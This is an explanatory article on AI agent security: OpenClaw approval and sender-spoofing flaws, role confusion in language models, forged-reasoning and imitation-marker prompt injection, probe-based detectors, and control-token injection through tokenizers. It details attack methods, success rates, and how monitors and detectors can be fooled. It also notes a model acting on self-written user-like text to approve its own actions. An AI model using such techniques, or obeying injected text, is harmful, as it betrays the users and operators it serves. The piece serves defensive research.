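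The record also has to contain everything that matters about the command. OSV's *GHSA-6x2m-hqfw-hvpj* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, describes how a client could reuse an approval for one node host on another. Release 2026.2.23 fixed this by storing the node's identity in the record. Another flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-hjvp-qhm6-wrh2* (2026) rates low, let a client reuse an approval after changing the command's environment variables. NixOS lists another bypass involving mismatched environments on the gateway and the node, in versions before 2026.6.5. These flaws are much smaller than the original one, but they kept appearing in the same code path for months. OpenClaw's documentation, as of October 2026, describes a stricter design for node hosts. The gateway stores the prepared command when it asks for approval and later sends that stored copy. It rejects the run if the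 caller has changed the command, directory or session in the meantime.

### Approval flags that the model fills in

In some agents, the model decides whether its own commands need approval. According to *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, the coding agent Cline has no fixed allowlist for terminal commands. Instead, the model evaluates each command and its arguments and sets a flag that marks whether a person should approve it. If the user has turned on automatic approval for safe commands, those that the model marks as safe run without a prompt.

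The runtime correctly attributes this flag to the model, but the flag shouldn't count as a check because it comes from the same output as the command. Whatever misled the model about one has probably misled it about the other. If text on a web page has led the model to treat a harmful command as a normal part of the task, the model is likely to mark the command as routine too. The same thing happens without an attacker when the model misjudges what a command does. A gate needs a decision from someone or something other than the requester. Claude Code's classifier is also a language model, but it at least evaluates each call separately.

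Cline's documentation suggests leaving automatic approval of commands off until the user has a specific reason to enable it. When the setting is off, the flag cannot cause a command to skip the user's approval.

A flag from the model is safe if it can only make the outcome stricter. Let 0 stand for allow, 1 for ask a person and 2 for deny. If p is the outcome under the operator's fixed policy and f is the model's flag, the runtime can use

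outcome = max(p, f)

If f can only tighten the policy, a wrong value can cause an unnecessary prompt or refusal, but it can never remove a prompt that the policy requires. When f decides alone, a single wrong value removes the gate. The copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* that came with release 2026.6.9 says that a tool call may include its own approval setting, but that this setting can only tighten the configured one. The drawback is that such a flag never saves the user a prompt, though developers usually want the flag for that purpose.

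### Sender names that anyone can take

Before any command reaches a firewall, the agent has to decide whose messages to act on. OpenClaw does this with an adapter for each chat service, which checks each message's sender against an allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues found 13 advisories in which an adapter checked a display name or username, which people can change, instead of the permanent identifier that the service also supplied.

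On Nextcloud Talk, each account has a permanent ID and a display name that its owner can change at will. OpenClaw's allowlist accepted a match on either. An operator who put "alice" on the list meant one person, but any user of that server who changed their display name to "alice" would also pass. The fix deletes the display-name comparison. It also removes "name" from the kinds of match that the function can report, so any code that still relied on a name match would fail the compiler's type check.

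When someone gives up a Telegram username, somebody else can register it. An operator who had allowlisted a trusted contact by username would then be trusting the new holder, even if that person never tried to impersonate anyone. Here too, OpenClaw now accepts only the permanent numeric ID. The project also wrote a tool that looks up each listed username's ID on Telegram and updates the operator's configuration. The tool can find only the current holder's ID, so the operator would have to notice if a username had already passed to someone else.

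Before the fix, one of OpenClaw's automated tests checked that a sender could get through if their username was on the list. The test passed, and the developers treated the behavior as a feature. The fix renamed the test and reversed its expected result. Such tests check that a program does what its developers intended, so they help little when the developers' assumption is wrong.

A permanent ID meets the definition of origin, because the chat service assigns it and the sender can't alter it. But the ID is only useful if the message came from the chat service. Ten more of the advisories concern adapters that accepted incoming requests without verifying the service's signature, often because of an exception for traffic from the same machine or through a proxy. An outsider who can send such a request can presumably write any sender ID in it. The fix was to verify a message authentication code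 on every request. For the phone service Twilio, the exception had been a documented option, described as "less secure".

### 470 advisories from one project

The study by Suwansathit and colleagues covers 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. The advisories arrived in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit, 150 in the second half of February, and 247 in March and April. The researchers sorted each advisory by the component where the flaw occurred, related the components to the stages of an attack, and, for representative cases, compared the code before and after the fix.

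| Component | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Chat-service adapters | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command allowlist and approval rules | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls, including browser and file tools | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container that isolates the agent's tools | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
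| Connection to the model provider | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

The gateway also has the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. In February the command allowlist was the largest group, because its text-matching misread many ways of writing a command, but reports about the gateway and the adapters then grew faster.

The paper's main finding is that each component, and often each function, had its own rule for what to trust. Developers wrote the adapters separately, with no shared code for identifying a sender, and 13 times they used the changeable name. The theft of the gateway token and the rewriting of the approval settings fit the same pattern. One piece of code depended on the assumption that tool calls would name only safe addresses, and another on the assumption that anyone who could run commands was also entitled to change the rules for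 running them. Each assumption was reasonable as long as everyone involved was friendly. No single part of the system had access to the whole path from the model's tool call to the command on the host, so none could reject the combination of steps.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend one shared function for identifying senders and one policy check that covers both who started a request and exactly what was requested. The shared function seems a clear improvement because a developer could fix a mistake once for every chat service. The paper's own counts suggest that a central check also carries a risk. The gateway is already the most central part of OpenClaw, and CVE-2026-28466 was a mistake in how it handled requests. A central check would need to be small and well tested, as Anderson required of the reference monitor.

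The counts are much better evidence about OpenClaw than about agents in general. The project was a few months old, its popularity attracted researchers before it had a mature process for handling their reports, and the numbers partly reflect where those researchers chose to look. The advisories are also not independent, since one patch can close two of them and one person can report a whole family. Some of the paper's detailed breakdowns still use the February snapshot of 190 advisories and don't add up to the totals in the table. The 11 advisories about text the model reads almost certainly don't measure how common prompt injection is, because people file advisories about code, and a stranger's email can mislead a model even when no code is faulty.

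The underlying practice is probably not unique to OpenClaw. Mellafe Zuvic found that three widely used toolkits also leave the values in a tool call unchecked by default. But we can't estimate rates from one project, such as the share of agents that would accept a forged approval.

Similar flaws elsewhere are also difficult to count. GitLab's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026) lists CVE-2026-28466 under improper input validation, confused deputy and incorrect authorization, so a search for CWE-807 would miss it. The same search would also miss the Next.js flaw.

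### Outsiders' text under a system label

The flaws described so far misled ordinary code, but four advisories that OpenClaw published in April 2026 concern internal signals that the model reads. OpenClaw's runtime posts system events into the agent's conversation to tell the model what is happening in the software, for example that a long command has finished. Trusted events appear under a system label. Events that contain text from elsewhere should appear under a label that marks them as untrusted, but in four places they did not.

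The wake hook is an address where another program can send a notification that starts the agent working. According to OSV's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026), the text of these notifications went into the trusted system channel. The other program had to authenticate, but authentication only proves which program sent the notification. The text could still include an outsider's words, such as the subject line of a supplier's email.

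OSV's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) covers output from background tasks, including commands that finished on the local machine and missed a downgrade the developers had intended for them. GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) covers external input that reached trusted events through another kind of hook. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) covers the output of scheduled jobs that an outside notification triggered.

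| What received the trusted label | Published | Fixed in | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake-hook text | April 9 | 2026.4.8 | 8.5, high (v4.0) |
| Background output | April 9 | 2026.4.8 | 7.3, high (v4.0) |
| External input through agent hooks | April 17 | 2026.4.10 | 7.5, high (v3.1) |
| Scheduled-job output | April 25 | 2026.4.20 | 1.7, low (v4.0) to 6.3, medium (v4.0) |

The severity ratings vary, which is odd because the mechanism is nearly the same in all four. OpenClaw's advisory on scheduled jobs rates the severity as low, on the grounds that a false label can strengthen a prompt injection but does not by itself bypass the gateway's authentication, the tool policy or the sandbox. This argument works for the office assistant, because the firewall would still check for the finance manager's approval.

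The argument applies only if the firewall is switched on, though. According to OpenClaw's documentation in May 2026, commands on the host ran without approval prompts unless the operator chose a stricter setting. With those defaults, an attacker who persuaded the model would have faced no approval check. The score for the wake hook assumes high losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which is reasonable in that case. The scorers seem to disagree mostly about how much of the damage after a successful injection to attribute to the label.

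The scheduled-job flaw has three CVSS scores. GitLab gives it 5.3 under version 3.1. Under version 4.0, OSV's *CVE-2026-44999* (2026) gives it 6.3, while Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37320 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives it 1.7. The lower score is adjusted because no exploit has been reported, which probably explains most of the gap. One of the version 4.0 scores also counts a small loss of confidentiality, while the other counts a small loss of integrity. An operator deciding which patch to install first would learn more from checking whether approvals are on than from comparing these scores.

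According to Positive Technologies, the fix for scheduled jobs keeps the untrusted label on the event through every function that handles it on the way to the conversation. That fixes this path. But the flaw arose because an event without the label counted as trusted, so the label must be added and preserved on every path that carries outside text. Each of the four advisories describes a path where this wasn't done. If events counted as untrusted unless the runtime's own code marked them otherwise, losing a label would only cause a genuine event to be treated as untrusted. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for allowlists rests on the same reasoning.

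Suwansathit and colleagues describe a related flaw in messages between agents. OpenClaw can route a prompt from one agent's session into another's. Model providers expect a conversation to alternate between user and model, so the runtime stored these prompts as user messages, indistinguishable from what the user had typed. Anyone who misled one agent could therefore give another agent instructions with the user's authority. OpenClaw's fix adds a separate field to each message that records whether it came from an outside user, another session or the system. The code that builds the agent's long-term memory now skips messages from other sessions.

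Outsiders cannot spoof this field because the runtime fills it in and they have no way to write to it. The approval fields have been protected in the same way since the gateway began to strip them. According to the paper, this field is safe because the software accepts only those three values. That format check is not enough on its own, because someone who could write to the field would choose the most trusted of the three.

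Ordinary code can read the new field and apply a fixed rule to it, but the model never sees the field. Instead, the runtime puts a short note in front of the message, marking it as coming from another session. The note enters the same stream of tokens as everything else, so its effect depends on how much weight the model gives it.

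## How language models work out who is speaking

Role markers, like OpenClaw's note about messages from other sessions, help only if the model takes them into account. In 2026, two research groups each found that, to work out the source of what they read, models often rely on cues that an outsider can imitate.

Role confusion occurs when a model treats text as if it came from the wrong source. Role spoofing is prompt injection that deliberately causes this error, for example with a supplier's email that reads like a message from the bookkeeper.

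### A correct rule that models need not learn

Before the model reads a conversation, software marks the start of each message with a special token, a vocabulary entry reserved for that purpose, followed by an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool". If somebody types the marker's name into an email, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) should turn it into several ordinary tokens instead of the reserved one. The model could therefore identify every role correctly by looking back to the last genuine marker and reading the word after it.

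Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, prove that a network with only two layers can follow this rule. The first layer notes what comes just before each token. The second layer picks a position to read the role from, by giving each position j a score:

score(j) = κj + β(n_j + s_j + ηf_j)

Here n_j is 1 if the token at position j is the word for "user" or "tool", and 0 otherwise. The value s_j is close to 1 if a genuine marker comes just before the token, and f_j is close to 1 if an imitation does, that is, ordinary text that spells out a marker. The positive number κ raises the score of later positions and must be large enough for the latest marker to score clearly higher than earlier ones. The number β is much larger than κ, so position alone cannot outweigh the terms in the bracket.

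The network's answer depends on η, which sets how much an imitation marker counts. When η = 0, the network uses the role after the last genuine marker, which is correct in every conversation up to a fixed length. When η = 1, it uses the role after the last marker, genuine or imitation, so an email containing an imitation marker can supply the role.

If the training conversations contain no imitation markers, f_j is 0 everywhere and η drops out of the formula. The safe and unsafe settings then give the same results on every training example, so training has no error to correct.

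A third setting of the same network identifies the speaker from the content of the text, without using the markers. It scores each word x by log(P_user(x)/P_tool(x)), which is positive if the word is more common in user messages than in tool output, and averages the scores of nearby words. This also works well on ordinary conversations, because people tend to write short requests and tools tend to return structured data.

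| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Use the last marker, genuine or imitation | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Use the last genuine marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The two faulty rules are cases of trust by format. They give the right answer on all the training data but fail when a stranger's email imitates the user. The proof shows what a network can do. Edelman and colleagues don't claim to show which rule training selects, and finding that out takes experiments on real models.

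### Probes trained on identical text

Ye and colleagues looked for the answer in the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. Their role probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations h_t at token t and estimates the role. One of its outputs is

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

and there are matching scores for the other roles.

To train the probe, Ye and colleagues took 1,250 passages of web text for each model and put each passage inside five different sets of markers: system, user, tool, the model's answers and the model's private reasoning. Because the words were the same in all five copies, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers. Real conversations would make poor training data because user text comes with user markers and also reads like user text, so nobody could tell which of the two the probe had learned.

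They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% on the reasoning score, while the user's text and the model's answers averaged 5% or less. When the researchers removed every marker, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the reasoning averaged 85% on the reasoning score and only 2% on Userness.

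This is odd behavior for a probe that had learned only the effect of markers. Ye and colleagues conclude that markers and style affect the same internal feature, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

The office assistant's problem is closer to another of their tests, in which user-written text appears inside tool output. Across 200 real conversations and four open models, this text scored between 76% and 88% on Userness despite its tool markers. System text scores lower as system text the further it is from the start of the conversation, and adding more system markers doesn't raise the score. If a company writes very long standing instructions, the later ones may therefore carry less authority.

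### What happens when the style goes but the argument stays

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Ye and colleagues also tested behavior. Their attack adds a passage that imitates the target model's private reasoning and concludes that a harmful request is allowed. Models normally act on their own reasoning without re-examining it, so the attack works if the model treats any text in that style as its own.

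The researchers tested this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of the requests when the requests were sent plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning added, they complied with about 60% on average, ranging from 17% for the most resistant model to more than 80% for the least resistant ones. In an agent test, a web page contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

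Absurd justifications, such as one based on the color of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% vs. 63% of the time), so persuasion doesn't explain these results.

Style explains the attacks' success much better. The researchers had another model rewrite each forged passage to keep its argument but remove the target model's characteristic phrasing. The attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing a single two-word phrase cut it by 19%.

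The probe scores, measured before the model had written anything, also predicted which attacks would succeed. Over 626 attempts with forged reasoning, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest. These attempts included both original and rewritten passages, so part of the rise reflects the drop from 61% to 10% already seen between the two.

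Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers placed the same command in 212 framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. The relationship also held among only the framings that claimed to come from the user. Simply stating where the text came from, which anyone can do, changed how the model represented its source.

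Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. In a longer write-up of the paper, Ye and colleagues describe a known pattern in which Claude writes text that sounds like a user's command and later acts on it as if the user had written it. They point out that a model could approve its own actions this way. The office assistant, for example, could make a payment that the bookkeeper never requested. The fix is the server-side record from the OpenClaw case, because the runtime can track which messages the model wrote.

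The probes covered only four open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and role perception might work differently in larger ones. According to the write-up, the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues think these models have learned to distrust text that resembles reasoning, including their own reasoning, but that they still don't read the markers correctly. This explanation is plausible, but the probes can't test it on closed models because they need access to a model's activations.

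### Injected requests compared with genuine ones

An attacker can imitate markers as well as style. The tokenizer breaks the imitation into ordinary tokens, so a model that identified speakers only by the real markers would ignore it. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) found that putting injected text into a model's message format raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark.

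Edelman and colleagues combined imitation markers with text that reads like a user's request. They wanted to know whether models treat such a request as the user's own. The success rate alone can't show this, because a model may refuse a harmful request no matter who makes it. They therefore measured how often each model carried out the same kind of task when the real user asked for it, and compared the two rates:

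ratio = success rate when injected ÷ success rate when the user asks

A value of 100% means the model carries out injected requests as often as genuine ones. For each model, the researchers drew more than 100 random task pairs from AgentDojo's workspace section.

| Model | Ratio | Success when injected | Success when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
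| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Claude Opus 5's figure exceeds 100% by less than the margin of error, and Edelman and colleagues doubt that the model prefers outsiders to its user. The ratio also doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Opus 5 carried out the injected task in only 29.7% of cases, partly because AgentDojo includes blatantly malicious tasks that a careful model will refuse no matter who asks.

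To remove that complication, the researchers built their own test environment, in which any task could be the user's or the attacker's. It has 24 tasks in five settings, including bank accounts, email and calendars. In each run, the agent reads something with one tool and then must act with another. Every correct answer is an action, so the researchers can see directly whether the agent followed the user or the injected text.

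The attack succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. It succeeded in 98.8% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5, 98.5% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 72.5% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although Gemini 3.1 Pro partly resisted this attack, its ratio on AgentDojo was among the highest.

These results are more worrying for the office assistant than the AgentDojo results, because an ordinary request gives a model no reason for suspicion except its source, and an attacker may need nothing more. The researchers also deliberately included some tasks that are harmful when an outsider requests them, such as wiring the total of an invoice to an external account, which a bookkeeper might legitimately request.

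### Separating content from structure

Both of the faulty rules give the wrong answer on a full imitation, so its success doesn't show which rule a model uses. Edelman and colleagues separated the two rules with a test called "Who Said What". They gave the model a finished conversation, picked a few words that occurred in it only once, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no".

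To make the content misleading, the researchers put the text of several consecutive messages from a real conversation inside one message, without imitation markers. A model that judges by content will attribute some of this text to the wrong speaker. To test structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gave no clue to the role, and added imitation markers. A model that accepts any marker will misidentify the speaker in these messages.

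Models differed a lot. Imitation markers fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Few models seemed to use the correct rule. The results also changed with the wording of the question, so they are better evidence that both weaknesses exist than of how much a particular model relies on content or markers. They still qualify Ye and colleagues' emphasis on style, because the imitation of structure matters more for some models.

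Why would a model come to prefer one cue? To study this, Edelman and colleagues trained tiny models on an artificial language in three stages, each imitating a stage in the training of a real model:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the documents had no separators between messages, and the other 10% had separators made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, every message had genuine markers, and the model learned to respond differently to users and tools.
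3. In adversarial training, half of the documents contained a message with the wrong role's vocabulary, and the model had to respond according to the true role.

After the second stage, the models handled clean conversations almost perfectly and resisted imitation markers, but they were vulnerable to misleading content. Their attention, which shows what earlier text a model draws on, went almost entirely to nearby content. After the third stage, they resisted misleading content but were vulnerable to imitation markers. Their attention had moved to the most recent role word at the start of a message, whether or not the marker before it was genuine. Attacks that combined both cues worked before the third stage and only slightly less often after it.

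The adversarial training worked as its designers intended, but it replaced one faulty rule with another. As with η in the formula, none of the tuning data distinguished genuine markers from imitations, so nothing pushed the model toward the correct rule.

A tiny model with an invented vocabulary might not resemble a real one, so the researchers tested the same idea on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers, then tested both on attacks that neither had seen. The table gives the share of correct answers.

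| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other marker formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

After training, each copy resisted every new attack of the kind it had trained on. Training against imitation markers gave no protection from misleading content, and training against misleading content helped a little with foreign markers but not at all with the model's own. These results come from one model answering questions about a conversation, not from an agent acting on one. Still, they suggest one reason a model can resist many known injections and fail against a new kind.

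Developers could train against both cues at once. Edelman and colleagues don't report that experiment, but it would be the obvious next one.

### A detector that knows the right answer

Role confusion is easier to detect than most model errors because the right answer is known in advance. The software that builds the model's input can identify which parts came from a tool. If it can also determine what role the model has assigned to those parts, it can detect an error when that role doesn't match their actual source.

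Edelman and colleagues first tried quoting part of a message to the model and asking who had sent it. This worked perfectly on Gemma 4 31B (an open model from Google) and Qwen3.5-27B, which both misattributed part of the tool output in every injected case and in none of the clean ones. But the injected text can also influence the model's answer. When the attacker's text included an instruction about how to answer such questions, the method caught none of the attacks on Gemma and 25% of those on Qwen. It would also take a lot of computation, because the model would have to answer extra questions about everything it read.

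The better method reads the activations directly. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations at each token, and the detector flags a tool message m if

max over t in m of (w · h_t + b) > τ

where w and b are the probe's learned weights, a high value means that the model represents the token as something other than tool output, and τ is the threshold for an alarm. Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding a short injection in a long, harmless document, which would lower an average.

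The probe needs no examples of attacks. The researchers trained it on artificial conversations with genuine markers and random tokens as the text of every message. To their surprise, this worked better than training on realistic text. The result fits Ye and colleagues' reason for using identical text, because random tokens have no style for the probe to learn.

On both models, the probe detected more than 99% of successful injections with no false alarms, and it still detected every attack that included the instruction about how to answer. Probes trained on actual injections did worse. Probes built like those of Ye and colleagues also did worse, even though Edelman and colleagues picked the best of more than 100 versions.

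*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) also tested probes of the earlier kind as detectors on a Qwen and a Gemma model, and reports scores between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was exploratory and looked for user text that the model represented as system text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but both results suggest that the training method matters a great deal. Ye and colleagues trained their probes on single messages, while Edelman and colleagues used whole conversations.

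The probe raised no false alarms in about 2,150 clean test runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of about one in a thousand. At that rate, an assistant that reads thousands of emails a day might produce several false alarms daily. The test attacks were designed to fool the models, and an attacker who knew about the probe might find text that fooled both the models and the probe.

The detector cannot recognize an injection that involves no role spoofing. Suppose a supplier emails that its bank details have changed, without posing as anyone else, and the assistant updates the payment. The model correctly represented the email as tool output but acted on it anyway, so there is no disagreement to detect.

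The detector also depends on the runtime's own records. In the four OpenClaw advisories about system events, the runtime gave outsiders' text a trusted label, so a detector that compared the model's reading with that label would have found a match. A probe needs the model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider to run one.

### Why system cards report much lower rates

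Developers publish their own injection tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that an attacker has a 0.2% chance of success with one attempt and a 2.0% chance within 15. Edelman and colleagues report attack success rates of 29.7% on AgentDojo and 100% in their own environment for the same model.

Product safeguards don't explain this gap. Many of Anthropic's products scan tool results for injections before the model acts on them, but the 0.2% and 2.0% were measured without such safeguards, as were Edelman and colleagues' results.

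Part of the explanation could be that the main AgentDojo test left the attacker's text unescaped. Tool software often escapes outside text, rewriting characters such as quotation marks and line breaks so that they can't be confused with the structure around them. Skipping this step gave the attacker more freedom than the benchmark normally allows, though the tokenizer still prevented anyone from inserting a genuine marker.

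In further tests with escaping, GPT-5.4 remained vulnerable, with a ratio of 86.6% in YAML, AgentDojo's default data format, and 82.6% in JSON. Claude Opus 5 resisted the attack in YAML, but in JSON its ratio was 83.6% and it carried out 27.3% of the injected tasks. So escaping helps somewhat, but the choice of format made a large difference for Claude Opus 5. Relying on that difference would be unwise, since developers usually choose a data format for reasons unrelated to security.

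Differences between the attacks probably explain most of the gap. Anthropic's figures come from a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that people devised in a competition against leading models, selected because they worked on several of those models. Edelman and colleagues used attacks built to make a model mistake tool output for a message from its user. A model can resist the benchmark's attacks and still fail against these, much as the copy of Qwen trained against misleading content failed against imitation markers. The benchmark's scenarios also involve irreversible harm, such as destroying data. A model may refuse such requests because they are harmful, without noticing where they came from.

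Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give false reassurance, and its card includes tests with adaptive attackers. In one test, an automated attacker that had practiced on earlier models made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 scenarios.

Both numbers are correct, and they answer different questions. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

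1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.56% and k = 200, this is about 67%, or roughly 27 scenarios. The actual figure was 13, so the successes were concentrated in a minority of weak scenarios. A company can't learn from an average rate whether its own assistant resembles one of those.

Safeguards make finished products harder to hijack. In the coding test, adding Anthropic's probes cut successful attacks to 0.18% of attempts and the number of broken scenarios to 4. In a browser test, professional attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 alone. They failed in all 129 scenarios when it ran with auto mode, which scans incoming text and checks outgoing tool calls. The rates from Edelman and colleagues are therefore more relevant to a company that connects a model to its mailbox and bank account with few safeguards, and shouldn't be read as the chance of hijacking a well-defended product.

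The same card lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for injections typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The rates for attacks through tools and outside content are the relevant ones for an agent that reads email.

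Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that future models may lose this weakness entirely if developers add such attacks to the training data. Their Qwen results support this, since the copy trained against imitation markers resisted every new format in the test. They still consider the solution brittle, because adding more unusual cases doesn't guarantee that a model learns the correct rule. The copy that learned to spot imitation markers perfectly still attributed misleading content to the wrong speaker every time.

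## Keeping role markers out of reach of untrusted text

Edelman and colleagues fooled leading models with ordinary text that only looked like role markers. With many of the models that companies download and run themselves, an attacker can insert genuine markers, because by default the tokenizer converts a marker's name into the real marker wherever it occurs, including in a supplier's email. Even a model that relied only on genuine markers would then treat part of the email as a message from the bookkeeper.

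### From messages to tokens

The runtime stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some text. A chat template, which is a set of formatting rules, turns this list into one string with markers between the messages. The tokenizer then converts the string into numbers called token IDs. Each ID points to a vector that the model learned in training. Most IDs stand for words or pieces of words, but developers reserve a few for control tokens, which do things like open a turn or close a tool result.

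Tokenizers usually look for the names of control tokens before splitting up the remaining text. If the template has already joined the messages and markers into one string, the tokenizer cannot distinguish a marker the template added from the same characters in an email, so both become the control token. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that this is equivalent to SQL injection.

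The fix is to encode each message as plain text and add the markers afterwards:

```
function build_input(messages):
    ids = []
    for message in messages:
        require message.role in ALLOWED_ROLES   # set by the runtime
        body = encode_plain(message.text)       # cannot output a control token
        require body contains no control token
        ids += [START] + encode_plain(message.role) + body + [END]
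    return ids
```

`START` and `END` are token IDs, so producing them doesn't require tokenizing any text. If an email contains a marker's name, the name stays ordinary text, so an outsider can no longer put a genuine marker in the channel. This removes premise 3 of the argument for trust by format.

Many developers use Hugging Face's software library to run open models. Since August 2023, the library has offered an option that splits control tokens into ordinary ones. Willison thought the library's template function should also handle the problem, but wanted confirmation. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested this on 256 popular chat models in *Nameless Tokenization*. By default, all 256 tokenizers turned a marker's name in a message into the control token, and 99.6% also did so through the template function.

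With the splitting option on, 56.6% still let at least one marker through. The option covers only tokens that a model's publisher declares "special", and many publishers don't declare the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on. A developer who tested the option with a user marker could easily conclude that it worked. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models use. It affected 85% of the Qwen tokenizers in the test and none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI.

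### Control tokens without names

Yang and colleagues' fix, nameless tokenization, removes the text names of control tokens from the encoder that handles messages. The tokens keep their IDs and vectors, but the encoder can't produce them from any string. To add the real markers, the software runs the chat template with a placeholder in place of each message, records where the template added markers, and inserts their IDs directly. This method needs only the template's output, so one implementation works for every model family in the study.

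If E(t) is the set of token IDs that the encoder produces from a text t, and C is the set of control tokens, then

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

This holds because of how the encoder works, so nobody has to list the strings an attacker might try. Of the 16,415 altered marker names the researchers tested, 27.3% produced a control token without a defense, 5.1% did with the library's option, and none did with nameless tokenization.

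They then measured how models responded to the result. Five open models (Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-oss-20b) classified the sentiment of a text, judged whether one sentence follows from another, or answered a question from a passage. Each of the 296 items also contained an injected instruction to output a fixed string. Only the text around the instruction changed. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

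| How the instruction was presented | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| After misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| As a forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| As a forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| As a forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

The defense worked best against forged tool results, but only two of the five models have a tool role, and nearly all of the drop in successful attacks came from Qwen. Forged user turns still succeeded more than 90% of the time because the text still looked like a new turn.

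Forged system messages became more successful after the control tokens were removed. On Llama 3.1 8B, their success rate rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues point out that without the tokens, the same text sits inside the user's live turn, where the models were more likely to comply with it. The guarantee covers only which tokens reach the model, so the model's behavior can get worse while the guarantee holds.

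Results were better when the system message also told the model to treat the user's text as data. This instruction alone cut the success rate of plain injections to 4.1% on Llama and zero on Ministral, but forged user turns still succeeded at least 98% of the time on both. Adding nameless tokenization reduced the success rate of forged turns to 50.0% on Llama and 23.3% on Ministral. The instruction alone stopped almost all attacks on Gemma but had no effect on gpt-oss-20b.

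Nameless tokenization has almost no effect on normal performance. On prompts without an attack, the models received exactly the same tokens as before, and average accuracy was 88.9% instead of 89.1%, a difference that comes from one model whose answers vary slightly between runs. Filters that delete or rewrite marker names are more disruptive, because people sometimes need to discuss those names, such as when a programmer asks an agent to debug a chat template. In a 200-item test, models had to copy, identify, count or redact marker names in a log. They got 59.9% right with nameless tokenization, 24.1% when a filter replaced characters with look-alikes, and 2.2% when a filter deleted the names.

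### How much a genuine marker adds

In Yang and colleagues' main test, a forged user turn succeeded only 7.1 percentage points more often with a genuine control token than with the same characters as ordinary text. Zhan and colleagues found a much larger effect. They put a forged system message into tool results from the InjecAgent benchmark and counted an attack as successful if the model called the attacker's tool. They kept the characters identical and varied whether the markers reached the model as control tokens or ordinary ones.

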